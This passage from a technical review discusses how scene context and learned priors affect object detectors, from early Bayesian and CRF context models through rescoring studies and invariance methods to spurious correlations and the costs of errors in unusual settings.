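Bayes' rule gives good answers only if the prior fits the place where the system is used. Jamali and colleagues give the uncontroversial example that a lion is very unlikely in a city street. But a network has to learn its priors from a collection of photographs, and photographers and dataset builders decide what goes into it. In the collection that Torralba and colleagues used, 60 percent of the highway pictures contained no cars. Their system therefore learned that a highway is less likely to contain cars than a street is, which was true of the collection but would be a poor prior for a camera above a busy motorway.

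In the drill example, suppose that a building firm uses the classifier on photographs of bathrooms under renovation, where there are five drills for every hair dryer. The correct odds for the blurred object are now 10 to 1 in favour of the drill. The classifier combines the evidence correctly, but it learned its prior from photographs of finished homes, so it still labels the object a hair dryer with 96 percent confidence and is wrong ten times out of eleven.

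With a clear view, the same classifier would still recognise the drill, so a moderately wrong prior also causes errors mainly on unclear objects. An extreme prior is more dangerous. If a training collection contains no drills in bathrooms, simple counting puts their probability there at zero, and no appearance, however clear, can outweigh a prior of zero. Torralba and colleagues estimated their priors by counting. When the scene strongly implied that a kind of object was absent, their model rejected every detection of it, however confident the detector was. They acknowledge that the model may miss an out-of-context object unless the object itself gives a strong enough signal.

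A system can also misjudge the scene before it applies any prior. In one picture, a model misclassified the scene as a street and confused boats with cars.

### Appearance and scene as separate evidence

A further difficulty is that the likelihood in the full rule, P(L | O, C), depends on the surroundings as well as the object. Torralba and Sinha kept C in this term because the surroundings can affect how an object looks, for instance through its lighting or pose, but they concentrated on the prior and left this effect for later work. Using P(L | O), the probability of the appearance regardless of the surroundings, is simpler, but it is correct only if appearance and surroundings are independent once the object is known.

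An object's appearance often depends on the scene. For example, a boat's keel is visible when the boat is on a trailer but hidden when it is afloat. A classifier trained on boats afloat may fail to recognize the exposed hull, and could mislabel a boat on a trailer even if it gave the scene exactly the right weight.

Independence also fails when the two measurements overlap. A crop around a hair dryer usually includes a few tiles, so the appearance score already reflects some of the scene, and multiplying it by the prior counts the tiles again. *Object detection and localization using local and global features*, by Murphy, Torralba and colleagues, describes an earlier model that avoided this double counting by dividing the image features into separate sets, one for appearance and one for the scene. Their own detector does not assume independence, and its two sets may share features. It estimates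 an object's location once from local appearance and once from the whole scene, then raises the local estimate to the power of 0.5 and multiplies the two. The exponent balances the confidence of the two parts, which they trained separately.

An exponent can correct the balance on average, but it is the same for every picture. In the drill example, an exponent of 0.5 would reduce the clear view's evidence from 1000 to 1 to about 32 to 1. The hair dryer would then be more likely, by about 1.6 to 1, even though the classifier had counted the scene only once. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that fixed weights are a disadvantage compared with Bayes' rule, but they think the freedom to use any image features outweighs it.

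In these early systems, researchers could directly inspect how much weight the model gave the scene. A network trained on whole photographs has no separate prior and likelihood, so researchers have to infer that weight by altering the object or the surroundings and seeing how the network's answers change.

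## Detectors that were given context by design

Before deep learning, researchers often added context to a detector as a separate component. The detector scored a small window of the image by its appearance, and the component raised or lowered that score based on the surroundings. Researchers could test directly whether context helped by running the same detector on the same photographs with and without the component. On average it did, but often by only a point or two of average precision (on a scale of 0 to 100), and detection got worse for some classes.

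### Scene, viewpoint and size

Torralba and Sinha's method, contextual priming, started from coarse measurements of texture across the whole picture, without identifying anything in it. From training photographs, it learned how these measurements relate to the objects present. With C for the measurements, o for a class, x for a position and s for a size, their three-part prior is

P(o, x, s | C) = P(o | C) × P(x | o, C) × P(s | x, o, C)

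For cars in a street scene, the second factor would favour a horizontal band across the picture, and the third would favour a certain size within that band. Such a prior can also reduce computation because, as Jamali and colleagues explain, a detector given an object's likely location doesn't have to search every position at every scale.

Hoiem, Efros and Hebert (2006), in *Putting Objects in Perspective*, calculated the likely size from geometry. For an object standing on the ground,

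h = d × y / c

where h is the object's height in the image, d is the distance in the image from the horizon down to the object's base, y is its real height and c is the height of the camera. The most likely camera height was 1.67 metres, about eye level for a man. Hoiem and colleagues took the average height of a car (1.59 metres) from a consumer magazine and that of an adult (1.70 metres) from US health statistics.

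With the camera at 1.67 metres, an average adult whose feet are 100 pixels below the horizon should be about 102 pixels tall. A box 200 pixels tall in the same place would imply either a person 3.34 metres tall or a camera 85 centimetres above the ground. Other objects in the picture can help show which is right. If several cars are the right size for a camera at eye level, the box is probably a false detection.

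Hoiem and colleagues therefore estimated everything together:

P(θ, o, g | e) ∝ P(θ) × ∏ P(oᵢ | θ) × [P(oᵢ | e) / P(oᵢ)] × P(gᵢ | oᵢ) × [P(gᵢ | e) / P(gᵢ)]

Here θ is the viewpoint (camera height and horizon), oᵢ is the class and box of the i-th candidate object, gᵢ describes the surfaces around it, and e is the evidence in the image. The product runs over all candidates. An ordinary detector supplies P(oᵢ | e), and dividing by P(oᵢ) removes the detector's prior for how common the object is, so that the model doesn't count it twice. A confident car detection narrows down the viewpoint, which changes the likely size of every other object.

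In one street scene, this roughly doubled the share of cars and pedestrians found, with about the same number of false detections. That is only one example, and the model had limits. It assumed that everything stands on the ground, so it couldn't find people on rooftops. When Hoiem and colleagues estimated P(gᵢ) from 60 labelled photographs, the model relied too much on geometry, so they gave all the surface types equal probability instead. They suggest that the 60 photographs, which showed outdoor scenes in general, may have differed too much from the test photographs of Boston streets. Alternatively, the model may have double-counted evidence by treating neighbouring surfaces as independent.

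### Which labels belong together

Other researchers used the objects themselves as context. In 2007, Rabinovich, Vedaldi and colleagues, in *Objects in Context*, divided each image into segments, had a classifier give every segment a probability for each label, and then looked for the set of labels that agreed best. With segments S₁ to Sₖ and labels c₁ to cₖ, the probability of a set of labels is

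P(c₁, …, cₖ | S₁, …, Sₖ) = (1/Z) × ∏ P(cᵢ | Sᵢ) × exp(Σ φ(cᵢ, cⱼ))

The product measures how well each label fits its own segment. The sum adds a score φ for every pair of labels, and φ is higher for labels that often occur together. Z makes the probabilities add up to one. A model of this form is called a conditional random field.

In their example, a classifier has labelled a person, a racket, a court and a lemon in a photograph of a tennis match. Suppose that appearance favours "lemon" over "tennis ball" by 3 to 2, but the pair scores total 1 more with "tennis ball" than with "lemon". Because the model takes the exponential of these scores, that difference multiplies the odds of "tennis ball" by about 2.7, making them 1.8 to 1 in its favour.

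Rabinovich and colleagues obtained the pair scores in two ways. The first was to count co-occurrences in the training images. The second was to use Google Sets, a service that listed items related to a given word, and set φ to 1 for related labels and 0 for the rest. The table gives the average accuracy of the labels in percent, which is not comparable with average precision.

| Test collection | No context | Google Sets | Training co-occurrences |
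|---|---|---|---|
| MSRC | 45.0 | 58.1 | 68.4 |
| PASCAL | 61.8 | 63.4 | 74.2 |

These are the largest gains from any explicit context model described here, but the classifier was weak to begin with. It ignored colour and captured shape only indirectly. Rabinovich and colleagues blamed these limitations for most of the cases in which context replaced a correct label, such as "building" or "grass", with a wrong one. They expected a stronger classifier to remove many of the remaining errors.

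On PASCAL, counts from the training images added 12.4 points, while Google Sets added only 1.6. The counts may have worked better because they were graded rather than all-or-nothing, or because a list of related words is a poor guide to what appears in the same photograph. But the counts also came from the same collection as the test images, so some of their advantage may reflect how that collection was put together.

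The deformable part model, a leading detector of the period, used a simpler method. It found objects by matching a template of the whole object and templates of its movable parts, then passed each detection to a second classifier. For PASCAL's 20 classes, the second classifier received 25 numbers: the detection's score, the four coordinates of its box, and the highest score for each class anywhere in the image. A high-scoring bus detection anywhere in the image could therefore raise the score of an uncertain car detection.

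Choi and colleagues organised the classes as a tree in which each class depends directly on only one other. If bᵢ is 1 when class i is present and 0 when it is absent, then

P(b₁, …, bₙ) = P(b_root) × ∏ P(bᵢ | b_parent(i))

where the product covers every class except the root. With 100 classes, a tree has 99 links, compared with 4950 if every pair is linked. It also makes exact calculation practical, whereas Rabinovich and colleagues had to approximate Z from 40,000 random samples each time they updated the pair scores.

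Choi and colleagues thought PASCAL was a poor test of context because most of its images contain only one class of object, so they also used SUN 09, which has more objects per picture. Barnea and Ben-Shahar (2017) report in *Exploring the Bounds of the Utility of Context for Object Detection* that context raised average precision only slightly more on SUN 09 (1.31 points) than on PASCAL (1.05 points). Choi and colleagues later used their model to find objects that were unlikely given the rest of the picture. Others have proposed consistency checks based on a similar idea to defend against deliberate attacks.

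### Which sources helped, and which classes lost

By 2009, computer vision researchers broadly agreed that context was valuable, but people who needed a high-performing detector almost always used one that examined only local windows. In *An Empirical Study of Context in Object Detection*, Divvala, Hoiem and colleagues suggested two reasons: each team had tested context on its own dataset, often against a non-standard baseline, and researchers rarely agreed on what context meant. Divvala's group therefore added several sources of context to a publicly available deformable part model and tested the combined detector on PASCAL VOC 2008, a contest dataset of about 10,000 photographs and 20 classes.

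The researchers first lowered the detector's threshold until it returned at least 1000 boxes per image for each class, so that it would miss few objects. For each box, they then used the rest of the picture to estimate whether the object was likely to appear in the picture at all, whether it was likely to be at that location, and whether its size was plausible. A further classifier combined these estimates with the original score. If training gave any context measurement a negative weight, they set that measurement to zero and trained again.

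The table shows average precision for selected classes, and the mean over all 20 classes, with and without this scene context. Divvala and colleagues tested two versions of the detector.

| Class | 2007 detector | 2008 detector |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 6.7 / 15.8 | 14.4 / 18.1 |
| Dining table | 15.0 / 18.4 | 12.0 / 21.4 |
| Person | 26.4 / 28.7 | 36.6 / 39.5 |
| Dog | 6.3 / 7.9 | 11.4 / 7.7 |
| Bus | 19.2 / 17.7 | 22.7 / 23.9 |
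| Bicycle | 33.5 / 31.7 | 44.6 / 42.9 |
| Cow | 16.6 / 14.7 | 14.4 / 12.3 |
| Mean of 20 classes | 18.2 / 19.4 | 22.4 / 23.4 |

Adding context to the 2007 detector worsened results for bicycles, buses, cows and potted plants, and cats alone accounted for more than a third of the average gain. Adding it to the 2008 detector worsened results for aeroplanes, bicycles, bottles, cars, cows, dogs and motorbikes. Only bicycles and cows did worse with both detectors, so whether context worsened results for a class often depended as much on the detector as on the class.

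Divvala and colleagues report a larger overall gain for the 2007 detector, from 18.2 to 22.0, but most of it came from a later step that traced the object's outline, reclassified the object from the pixels inside, merged duplicate detections and adjusted the box. They count this step as context because it uses the pixels around an object to find its boundary. If context means only what lies outside the object, the gain from context is closer to 1.2 points than 3.8.

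To compare the sources, they measured how well each one predicted whether a class was anywhere in the image. Keywords that people had attached to similar-looking photographs on Flickr gave a mean average precision of 25.6. Whole-scene texture scored 23.9, the rough 3D layout 21.5 and estimated geography 15.1. All four together reached 31.2, so their information didn't fully overlap. Geography was weak partly because it can't separate indoor classes, such as sofas and televisions.

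Context helped most, however, by estimating an object's size, rather than by predicting its presence. On the validation photographs, using all the scene context raised the mean from 18.5 to 20.5. The mean reached only 19.2 without the size estimate, 19.8 without the presence estimate, and 20.2 without the location estimate. The differences are small, but they support Hoiem and colleagues' emphasis on size.

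Context helped most with objects that were hard to see, as expected from Bayes' rule. Average precision rose from 6.7 to 12.0 for objects smaller than the median and from 9.3 to 9.7 for larger ones. It rose by 2.7 points for partly hidden objects and by 1.1 for the rest. These figures appear to include the outline step, so they don't measure the effect of the surroundings alone.

The remaining mistakes were also more understandable. There were fewer false detections on empty background, and more of the errors were confusions between similar classes, such as cows and horses or buses and cars. Context does little to distinguish animals that live in the same fields. Divvala and colleagues also looked at the pictures in which context had most lowered the confidence of the best detection, and found that it had mostly harmed detection of objects outside their typical surroundings.

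Later systems had similarly mixed results. Barnea and Ben-Shahar compared 12 papers that reported scores by class and found that, on PASCAL, most methods improved most classes by less than 2 points. The exceptions were bottles, horses, aeroplanes, trains and cats. They also found a few systems that helped most classes. Mottaghi, Chen and colleagues, who had labelled every pixel of the PASCAL VOC 2010 detection images, described one of these in *The Role of Context for Object Detection and Semantic Segmentation in the Wild*. In *The Role of Context Selection in Object Detection* (2016), Yu and colleagues chose which objects to use as context and raised mean average precision on SUN RGB-D from 45.47 to 48.25.

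### How much perfect knowledge could add

Small gains from context might mean that researchers had used it badly, or that it could help only a little. To find out, Barnea and Ben-Shahar calculated how much a detector could improve if it were given the true surroundings and combined them optimally with its own confidence.

They took the detections that Faster R-CNN had made on COCO and sorted those of each class into ten groups by confidence. They then split every group in two by a fact taken from the human labels, such as whether the image contained a computer mouse somewhere else. Finally, they ranked the 20 groups by their ratio of true to false detections and calculated

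AP = Σ pᵢ × Δrᵢ

where pᵢ is the precision once the i-th group has been added and Δrᵢ is the recall that this group contributes. Ranking by the ratio doesn't always give the highest possible score when the groups contain different numbers of true detections. But when Barnea and Ben-Shahar tried every possible order with fewer groups, they never found an improvement of more than 0.17 points.

Context can help a detector only by separating true and false detections that looked equally convincing. In an invented example, a detector reports 120 suitcases with equal confidence, of which 60 are real, and misses none. Its precision is 0.5 at every level of recall, so its average precision is 50. Of these detections, 50 of the real suitcases but only 10 of the false ones are in pictures with another suitcase. Ranking the detections in those pictures first gives a precision of 50/60 for the first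 five-sixths of recall and 60/120 for the rest, which raises average precision to 78. If the false detections were just as likely as the real ones to have another suitcase nearby, using that information would not change average precision.

Barnea and Ben-Shahar tested facts about which objects were present, facts about where they were relative to the detection, and pairs of such facts. For suitcases, the best fact was that the image contained another suitcase, which could add up to 5.5 points. For hot dogs, it was that the image contained a person and another hot dog, which could add up to 4.7. Cats could gain at most 1.6 points and zebras 1.5. Most classes could gain more than 2, and for 70 percent of them the best fact concerned only which objects were present.

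These figures assume perfect knowledge of the surroundings, so a real system would gain less from the same facts. But they cover only one or two facts at a time, and a system that considered everything in the image could in principle exceed them. The gains also depend on the detector. Scene context added 9.1 points for cats with the 2007 detector, though on different photographs and with other kinds of context. A detector that recognises cats well seems likely to leave fewer errors for context to correct.

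The possible gains were smaller still for a different detector on KITTI, a collection of road scenes recorded for research on self-driving cars. They were 0.7 points for cars, 1.8 for pedestrians and 1.6 for cyclists.

Barnea and Ben-Shahar then looked at which errors context could identify. For each class and type of error, they took equal numbers of the most confident true and false detections and measured how well the best single fact, or pair of facts, could separate them. The minimum possible accuracy was 50 percent. The results for KITTI, in percent, were:

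| Type of false detection | Cars | Pedestrians | Cyclists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another class of object | 75 | 67 | 58 |
| Background | 65 | 61 | 64 |
| Badly placed box | 57 | 55 | 54 |

On COCO, too, context was most useful for detecting confusions between classes and least useful for detecting badly placed boxes. Barnea and Ben-Shahar don't explain why confusions with the background were harder to detect than confusions between classes. Perhaps it's because a mislabelled object is usually surrounded by things that typically appear with it, and these point to the right label. If a detector calls a sheep a dog, the other sheep in the field are evidence against that label. But a patch of wall that a detector mistakes for a car may well be in a street, where a car would be plausible. The cyclists are an exception, so this can't be the whole explanation.

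The weakness with badly placed boxes arises because a box that covers only half of a suitcase has the same surroundings as one that fits it exactly. If those surroundings make a suitcase likely, context raises the confidence of both boxes without correcting the position of the bad one. The bad box can then rank above correct detections in other pictures, which lowers average precision. Barnea and Ben-Shahar suggest that this may be why context so often made results worse.

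It also explains why context appears less useful under stricter scoring. Raising the minimum overlap from 0.5 to 0.75 meant that more boxes counted as badly placed, and the possible gain on COCO fell for most classes to about what random facts would have given. Context may therefore score low under a strict overlap rule and still help show which objects are present. Someone who only needs to know whether a photograph contains a suitcase may gain more from context than the score suggests.

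### After networks took in the whole image

Separate context models became less common partly because improving the detector itself helped more. In Divvala and colleagues' tests, replacing the 2007 detector with the 2008 version raised the mean score by 4.2 points, more than three times as much as adding scene context to the older one. Using context also required extra training data, including a database of about six million photographs.

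Convolutional networks then made a separate scene model partly redundant. Each layer combines the outputs of neighbouring units in the previous layer, so units in deeper layers respond to larger areas, and eventually the entire image. The features used to classify a region can therefore already contain information about the road or room around it. Barnea and Ben-Shahar caution that nobody fully understood how much of this information networks could use.

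Jamali and colleagues describe a growing number of publications on context, many of them about difficult cases such as small or camouflaged objects and classes with few training examples. Some researchers built relationships between objects into the network itself. Relation Networks, for instance, added a component to Faster R-CNN that compares the candidate objects with one another.

A detector that processes the whole image can still produce detections that obviously conflict, such as the banana inside a clock. In 2019, Pato and colleagues tested how much a separate rescoring step could improve such a detector's results. Their network took the whole list of detections as input and predicted a new confidence for each. Like the second classifier in the deformable part model, it received no pixels. The input described each detection with 85 numbers: its confidence, its class (one number for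 each of COCO's 80 classes) and the position and size of its box. During training, the target was the detection's overlap with the true object, or zero if the detection was false, so the network learned to rank well-placed boxes above poorly placed ones.

Across four detectors, average precision on COCO rose by 0.4 to 1 point. The gains were larger at a minimum overlap of 0.5 than at 0.75, in line with Barnea and Ben-Shahar's analysis. With the strongest detector, no class lost more than 0.4 points, a much smaller loss than with the models of 2009. Toasters gained 3.2 points, but COCO has too few of them for the figure to be reliable. Hot dogs gained 1.6 points and zebras lost 0.2, which fits the high limit that Barnea and Ben-Shahar had calculated for hot dogs and the low one for zebras.

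Context accounted for only part of the improvement. The network also learned to suppress duplicate detections, such as a second tie on a man wearing only one. Using the strongest detector, Pato and colleagues retrained the network with different parts of its input to see which mattered.

| Information about each detection | Average precision |
|---|---|
| No rescoring | 42.1 |
| Confidence only | 42.2 |
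| Confidence and box | 42.3 |
| Confidence and class | 42.4 |
| Confidence, class and box | 42.8 |
| Class and box, without confidence | 39.9 |

Knowing which classes were present, without their positions, added only 0.2 points over confidence alone. Classes and boxes together added 0.6. The larger gain could reflect the usual arrangement of objects, but a duplicate is also easiest to recognise from its class and position, so the table can't separate the two explanations.

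Using the correct answers to reassign confidences to the same boxes would have raised average precision from 42.1 to 55.8. This is the limit for any rescoring method, rather than for context alone, because it also assumes perfect knowledge of which boxes fit best. The learned network gained 0.7 of the possible 13.7 points.

Pato and colleagues' network also helped large objects more than small ones, by 1.2 points against 0.2 on the test photographs with the strongest detector. Divvala and colleagues found the opposite. Missing labels may be partly responsible. In one photograph of an aeroplane over a car park, people had labelled only 15 of hundreds of vehicles, so many correct detections counted as false. Pato and colleagues found that their network tended to lower the confidence of small, crowded objects, which improves the score when the labels are incomplete.

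They found that rescoring mainly corrected errors in the pictures it changed most. The network lowered the detector's confidence that the moon was a frisbee, that a rock beside a zebra was a sheep, and that objects near a horse were a sink and a toilet. Since the network received only classes, boxes and confidences, it would also have lowered the score of a real toilet in a paddock if the detector had been equally confident about it.

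## The view that it depends on where the system is used

According to the third view, whether a contextual cue is spurious depends on whether its association with the object holds where the system will be used. A program that assigns a low probability to toilets in paddocks will usually be right on a farm but often wrong at a music festival. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, compare photographs from Ireland, where most cows stand on grass, with photographs from India, where many more walk in city streets. Grass is therefore a much more useful cue for cows in Ireland than in India.

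### What "spurious" means

In statistics, a correlation is spurious if it isn't causal. Two things vary together by chance, or because a third thing drives both. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, give the example of tides and bright nights, which both depend on the moon. Changing the tide wouldn't brighten the night, but the correlation is stable and someone could use it to make predictions.

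Bell and Wang searched for machine-learning papers about spurious correlations and shortcuts, and classified the reasons given in 287 of them for objecting to a correlation. The last column of the table below shows how each reason applies to grass as a cue for "cow".

| Objection to the cue | Papers | Is grass spurious? |
|---|---|---|
| It fails on new data | 126 (44%) | Yes, if the system will meet cows elsewhere |
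| It is irrelevant to the task | 104 (36%) | Yes, because grass isn't part of a cow |
| Relying on it does harm | 80 (28%) | Depends on what the errors cost |
| A person wouldn't use it | 53 (18%) | Doubtful, because people use context too |
| It isn't causal | 12 (4%) | Debatable |

Some papers gave several reasons, and many were about text rather than photographs. Still, very few used the statistical definition. That definition also doesn't clearly settle the question of grass. Farmers put cows in pastures because cows eat grass, so the grass is part of the reason the cow is there.

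Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, call a feature "core" if it is always part of the object, and spurious if it merely tends to appear with the object. This distinction depends on the list of classes, which determines what the object is. ImageNet has a class for the tench, a freshwater fish, but none for anglers. Bell and Wang point out that in a photograph of an angler showing off a tench, the person counts as irrelevant only because of that list.

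Gardner and colleagues use a stricter definition in research on language, which Eisenstein (2022) explains in *Informativeness and Invariance*. They call a feature spurious if, by itself, it makes any label more likely than another. By that definition, a cow's horns in a photograph would be as spurious as the grass.

The most common objection, that the cue fails on new data, is closest to the third view. Bell and Wang criticize researchers for rarely specifying which new data they mean. No rule works on every possible set of photographs, so every correlation would count as spurious unless the new data were limited in some way. They conclude that spuriousness usually reflects what a developer or user expects and is rarely a property of the data. But once someone has specified where the system will be used and what counts as an error, measurements can still show whether a cue helps there.

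### Labels without objects

Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023) accept in *Spawrious* that spurious features are not always harmful, and give a more concrete criterion for when they are. A feature becomes harmful when it alone is enough to make a classifier output the label of an object that isn't in the picture.

They took this criterion from *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022), by Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, who found 322 such features across 233 ImageNet classes. About 15 percent of the training photographs of hummingbirds show a bird feeder, and another 15 percent show part of one. Four classifiers gave the label "hummingbird" to pictures of feeders without hummingbirds. They also labelled graffiti "freight car" and eucalyptus leaves "koala". Ordinary test scores don't reveal this, because the test set has few or no pictures of feeders alone.

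A photograph of a feeder alone is weak evidence of a fault, because ImageNet has no class for bird feeders and any label would have been wrong. Two photographs of bees on a feeder are better evidence, because the classifiers output "hummingbird" even though "bee" was an available label.

Mislabelling an empty feeder as a hummingbird matters more in some uses than in others. Someone who submits only close-ups of birds may never notice the error. A camera pointed at a feeder takes many pictures with no bird in them, and a program that labelled these as hummingbirds would overcount the birds' visits.

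Lynch and colleagues' benchmark, a set of generated pictures of four dog breeds, tests something slightly different from their criterion. In the simpler version, 97 percent of a breed's pictures in one training set, and 87 percent in the other, have a background that no other breed has. In the test set, every breed appears on a background that belonged to another breed in training. ResNet18, with ordinary training, classified 72 percent correctly at the easiest level and 66 percent at the hardest. Since every picture contains a dog, the test shows whether the background can override the object, but not whether the background alone is enough. It also represents an extreme setting, in which no breed appears in its usual surroundings.

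### The invariance argument

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) proposed comparing photographs from several settings to predict which associations will hold after deployment. For example, 80 percent of the cows in one country's photographs might stand in green pastures, and 90 percent in another's. The link between cows and grass varies, so it may vary more elsewhere, whereas a cow's own features identify it in both countries. A network should therefore keep the associations that are the same in every setting and discard the rest. Developers usually pool and shuffle their photographs before training, which destroys the information needed for this comparison.

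Kamath and colleagues analyse a simplified version with two labels and two cues. The first cue, which could be the animal's shape, is right 75 percent of the time in every setting. The second, which could be the background, is right 90 percent of the time in one training setting and 80 percent in the other. A network trained in the ordinary way relies on the second cue. In a new setting where that cue is right only 10 percent of the time, the network will be right on 10 percent of the pictures, while a network that used only the first cue would be right on 75 percent.

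To find the stable cues, Arjovsky and colleagues look for features Φ on which a single classifier is the best possible one in every setting at once. Their practical version minimises

Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ × ‖∇_w Rᵉ(w × Φ)‖² ], with the gradient taken at w = 1

where Rᵉ is the average loss in setting e, and Φ now stands for the network's output. The second term measures how much the loss in each setting would change if w scaled that output slightly up or down. If grass is more reliable in one setting than in another, a network that relies on grass will be too confident in one of them or not confident enough in the other, and the penalty will rise. The number λ determines how much the penalty counts.

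The practical version of the invariance method can fail even in simple cases. Kamath and colleagues changed the example so that the first cue was right 90 percent of the time, while the second was right 80 percent of the time in one training setting and 75 percent in the other. When the second cue's accuracy dropped to 10 percent, the squared-error loss was 0.18 for a predictor that used only the stable cue, 0.28 for ordinary training and 0.38 for the practical version. The practical version had relied on the unstable cue more than ordinary training did.

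### Why one collection isn't enough

A deeper difficulty for the argument is that a single pooled collection doesn't show which associations will hold elsewhere. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) prove this in *ZIN* with another example of two labels and two cues. If the cues are again shape and background, the pooled pictures divide as follows.

| Which cue gives the correct label | Share of pictures |
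|---|---|
| Both | 63.75% |
| Shape only | 11.25% |
| Background only | 21.25% |
| Neither | 3.75% |

These figures could arise in two ways, both with equal numbers of pictures from two places. In the first case, shape is the stable cue, right 75 percent of the time in both places, while background is right 80 percent of the time in one and 90 percent in the other. In the second, background is the stable cue, right 85 percent of the time in both places, while shape is right 80 percent of the time in one and 70 percent in the other. No one can tell from the pooled pictures alone which case produced them.

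Some methods try to guess which pictures came from which place. Lin and colleagues tested one of them, EIIL, on coloured digits. In new conditions it was 67.2 percent accurate when shape was the stable cue, but only 17.8 percent accurate when colour was. When the true sources were marked, the invariance method was 66.4 percent accurate with shape as the stable cue and 84.7 percent accurate with colour. Lin and colleagues show that other records can sometimes replace the marks, such as the time or location of each picture, both of which camera traps provide.

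Even when photographs are marked by source, they show only how associations vary among those sources. If grass were an equally reliable cue in all of them, it would appear stable but fail in photographs taken on a beach. *Out-of-Distribution Optimality of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2023) states that data from the training settings are not enough to compute the worst loss over settings that include unseen ones. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), which concerns text classification, still gives variation in the spurious cues across training settings as a condition for its method to work. A developer therefore has to assume something about the place of use or collect photographs there.

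### The break-even point

Suppose that a developer can choose between two models. One uses the whole image and is right on 90 percent of photographs in usual settings and 60 percent in unusual ones. The other uses only the object and is right on 80 percent in both. These are invented figures. If u is the share of photographs with unusual settings, the whole-image model's average accuracy in percent is

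90 × (1 − u) + 60 × u = 90 − 30u

This equals 80 when

u = (90 − 80) / (90 − 60) = 1/3

The whole-image model is better on average as long as fewer than a third of the photographs are unusual. In general, the two approaches do equally well when the share of unusual photographs is G / (G + L), where G is the number of points that context adds in usual settings and L is the number it subtracts in unusual ones. Here that is 10 / (10 + 20), or one third. For the buses and boats, the combined rule scored 10 points higher than shape alone in matching surroundings and 10 points lower in mismatched ones, so it would be better on average as long as fewer than half the vehicles were out of place.

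The break-even share depends heavily on how accurate the object-only model is. If its accuracy rose from 80 to 85 percent, the break-even share would fall from a third to a sixth. A cue that was worth using can therefore stop being worth using when a better object recogniser appears, even if the system is still used in the same place.

A developer who has labelled photographs from the place of use can run both models on them instead of calculating any of this. But if one photograph in a hundred is unusual, a sample of 200 will contain only about two. The sample will show which model is better on average, but very little about how they perform on unusual photographs.

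A third option is to keep the contextual cue and relearn what it means in the new place. Eastwood and colleagues (2023), in *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier*, do this without new labels. A classifier that uses only stable cues labels the new pictures provisionally. A second classifier learns from these labels how the unstable cues relate to the classes there, with a correction for the first classifier's expected errors. For two classes, the method then combines the two probabilities:

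logit P(Y | S, U) = logit P(Y | S) + logit P(Y | U) − logit P(Y)

Here Y is the class, S the stable cues, U the unstable ones, and the logit is the logarithm of the odds. The subtraction avoids counting the class's overall frequency twice. The formula is Bayes' rule for cues that are independent once the class is known.

In one synthetic test, the stable cue was right 75 percent of the time and the unstable cue only 10 percent of the time in the new setting. Ordinary training gave an accuracy of 9.9 percent, the stable cue alone gave about 75, and the adapted classifier reached 89.2. With two classes, a classifier that learns to reverse a cue that is wrong 90 percent of the time can use it as well as one that is right 90 percent of the time. Such gains are harder to get with photographs. If objects appear against random backgrounds, the background contains no information to relearn. On PACS,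 a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, adaptation added only 2 to 3 points.

### When the unusual cases cost more

Average accuracy counts all errors equally. Suppose a conservation agency uses cameras to watch for rats on an island that has none. Nearly every photograph shows a familiar bird in its usual place, and misclassifying one of these birds does little harm. Missing the rare photograph of a rat is much worse, because the cameras are there to detect rats.

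For the two models above, suppose an error in an unusual setting counts c times as much as one in a usual setting. In 1000 photographs, 100 of them taken in unusual settings, the whole-image model makes 90 errors in usual settings and 40 in unusual ones, while the object-only model makes 180 and 20. The weighted totals are 90 + 40c and 180 + 20c, which are equal when c is 4.5. The table gives the same calculation for other shares of unusual settings.

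| Share of unusual photographs | Whole-image accuracy | Object-only accuracy | Object-only model costs less if c is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 89.7% | 80% | 49.5 |
| 5% | 88.5% | 80% | 9.5 |
| 10% | 87% | 80% | 4.5 |
| 20% | 84% | 80% | 2 |
| 33.3% | 80% | 80% | 1 |

At a share of 5 percent, the whole-image model is 8.5 points more accurate, but it is the worse choice if an unusual error counts ten times as much as a usual one.

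Many researchers instead score a model by its loss in the worst group of pictures. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) defines these groups by class and context, such as cows on grass and cows on sand. By this measure the object-only model always scores better here, even if only one photograph in a million is unusual. Arjovsky and colleagues extend the idea to the worst of all possible settings, including hypothetical ones such as the Sun being switched off. Such measures are a sensible precaution when nobody knows how common the unusual cases will be, but they can be as misleading as the average when there is a reasonable estimate, because they don't reflect how rarely the worst case occurs.

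### What the other two views accept

People who consider context a fault can accept all of this arithmetic and have good reason to welcome the point about costs. But they reject the idea that a high score in one place makes a rule correct. A classifier that labels every green field "cow" has not recognised any cows, even if every field its owner photographs has a cow in it. They can add that the places where a system is used can change, as when plants grow around a camera or customers take a product to countries its developer never considered.

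Those who consider context a sensible prior accept that the prior has to fit the place of use, and they would recommend relearning it there. But they would question the choice between the two models. Some of the 20 points that the whole-image model loses in unusual settings may come from objects in plain view, and a model that weighted the scene correctly would lose fewer of those points.

They also deny that the seriousness of an error is a reason to discard evidence. They can argue that it is better to estimate the probability as well as possible, then consider how bad each error would be when deciding what to do. The blurred object in the bathroom had a 4 percent probability of being a drill. If missing a drill is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the system should raise an alarm at 4 percent, and it can still use the bathroom as evidence.

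This works only if the probability is about right. A classifier that counted the evidence from the bathroom twice would give the blurred drill a probability of 0.08 percent and raise no alarm. Checking for such errors requires labelled photographs of objects in unusual settings, which are scarce in most collections.

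## Whether composite images measure context or editing

Most of the evidence about context comes from pictures that researchers have edited. Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018), in *The Elephant in the Room*, cut an elephant out of one photograph and pasted it at various positions in a photograph of a living room. A strong detector of the time found the elephant in some positions, missed it in many others, and in one position labelled it a chair. The elephant also changed what the detector reported elsewhere in the room. In some versions the detector missed a cup or a book, and in one it labelled a chair as a couch.

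The detector found the elephant in one spot in the living room and missed it in another. The room was the same both times, so the mismatch between elephant and room doesn't easily explain the difference.

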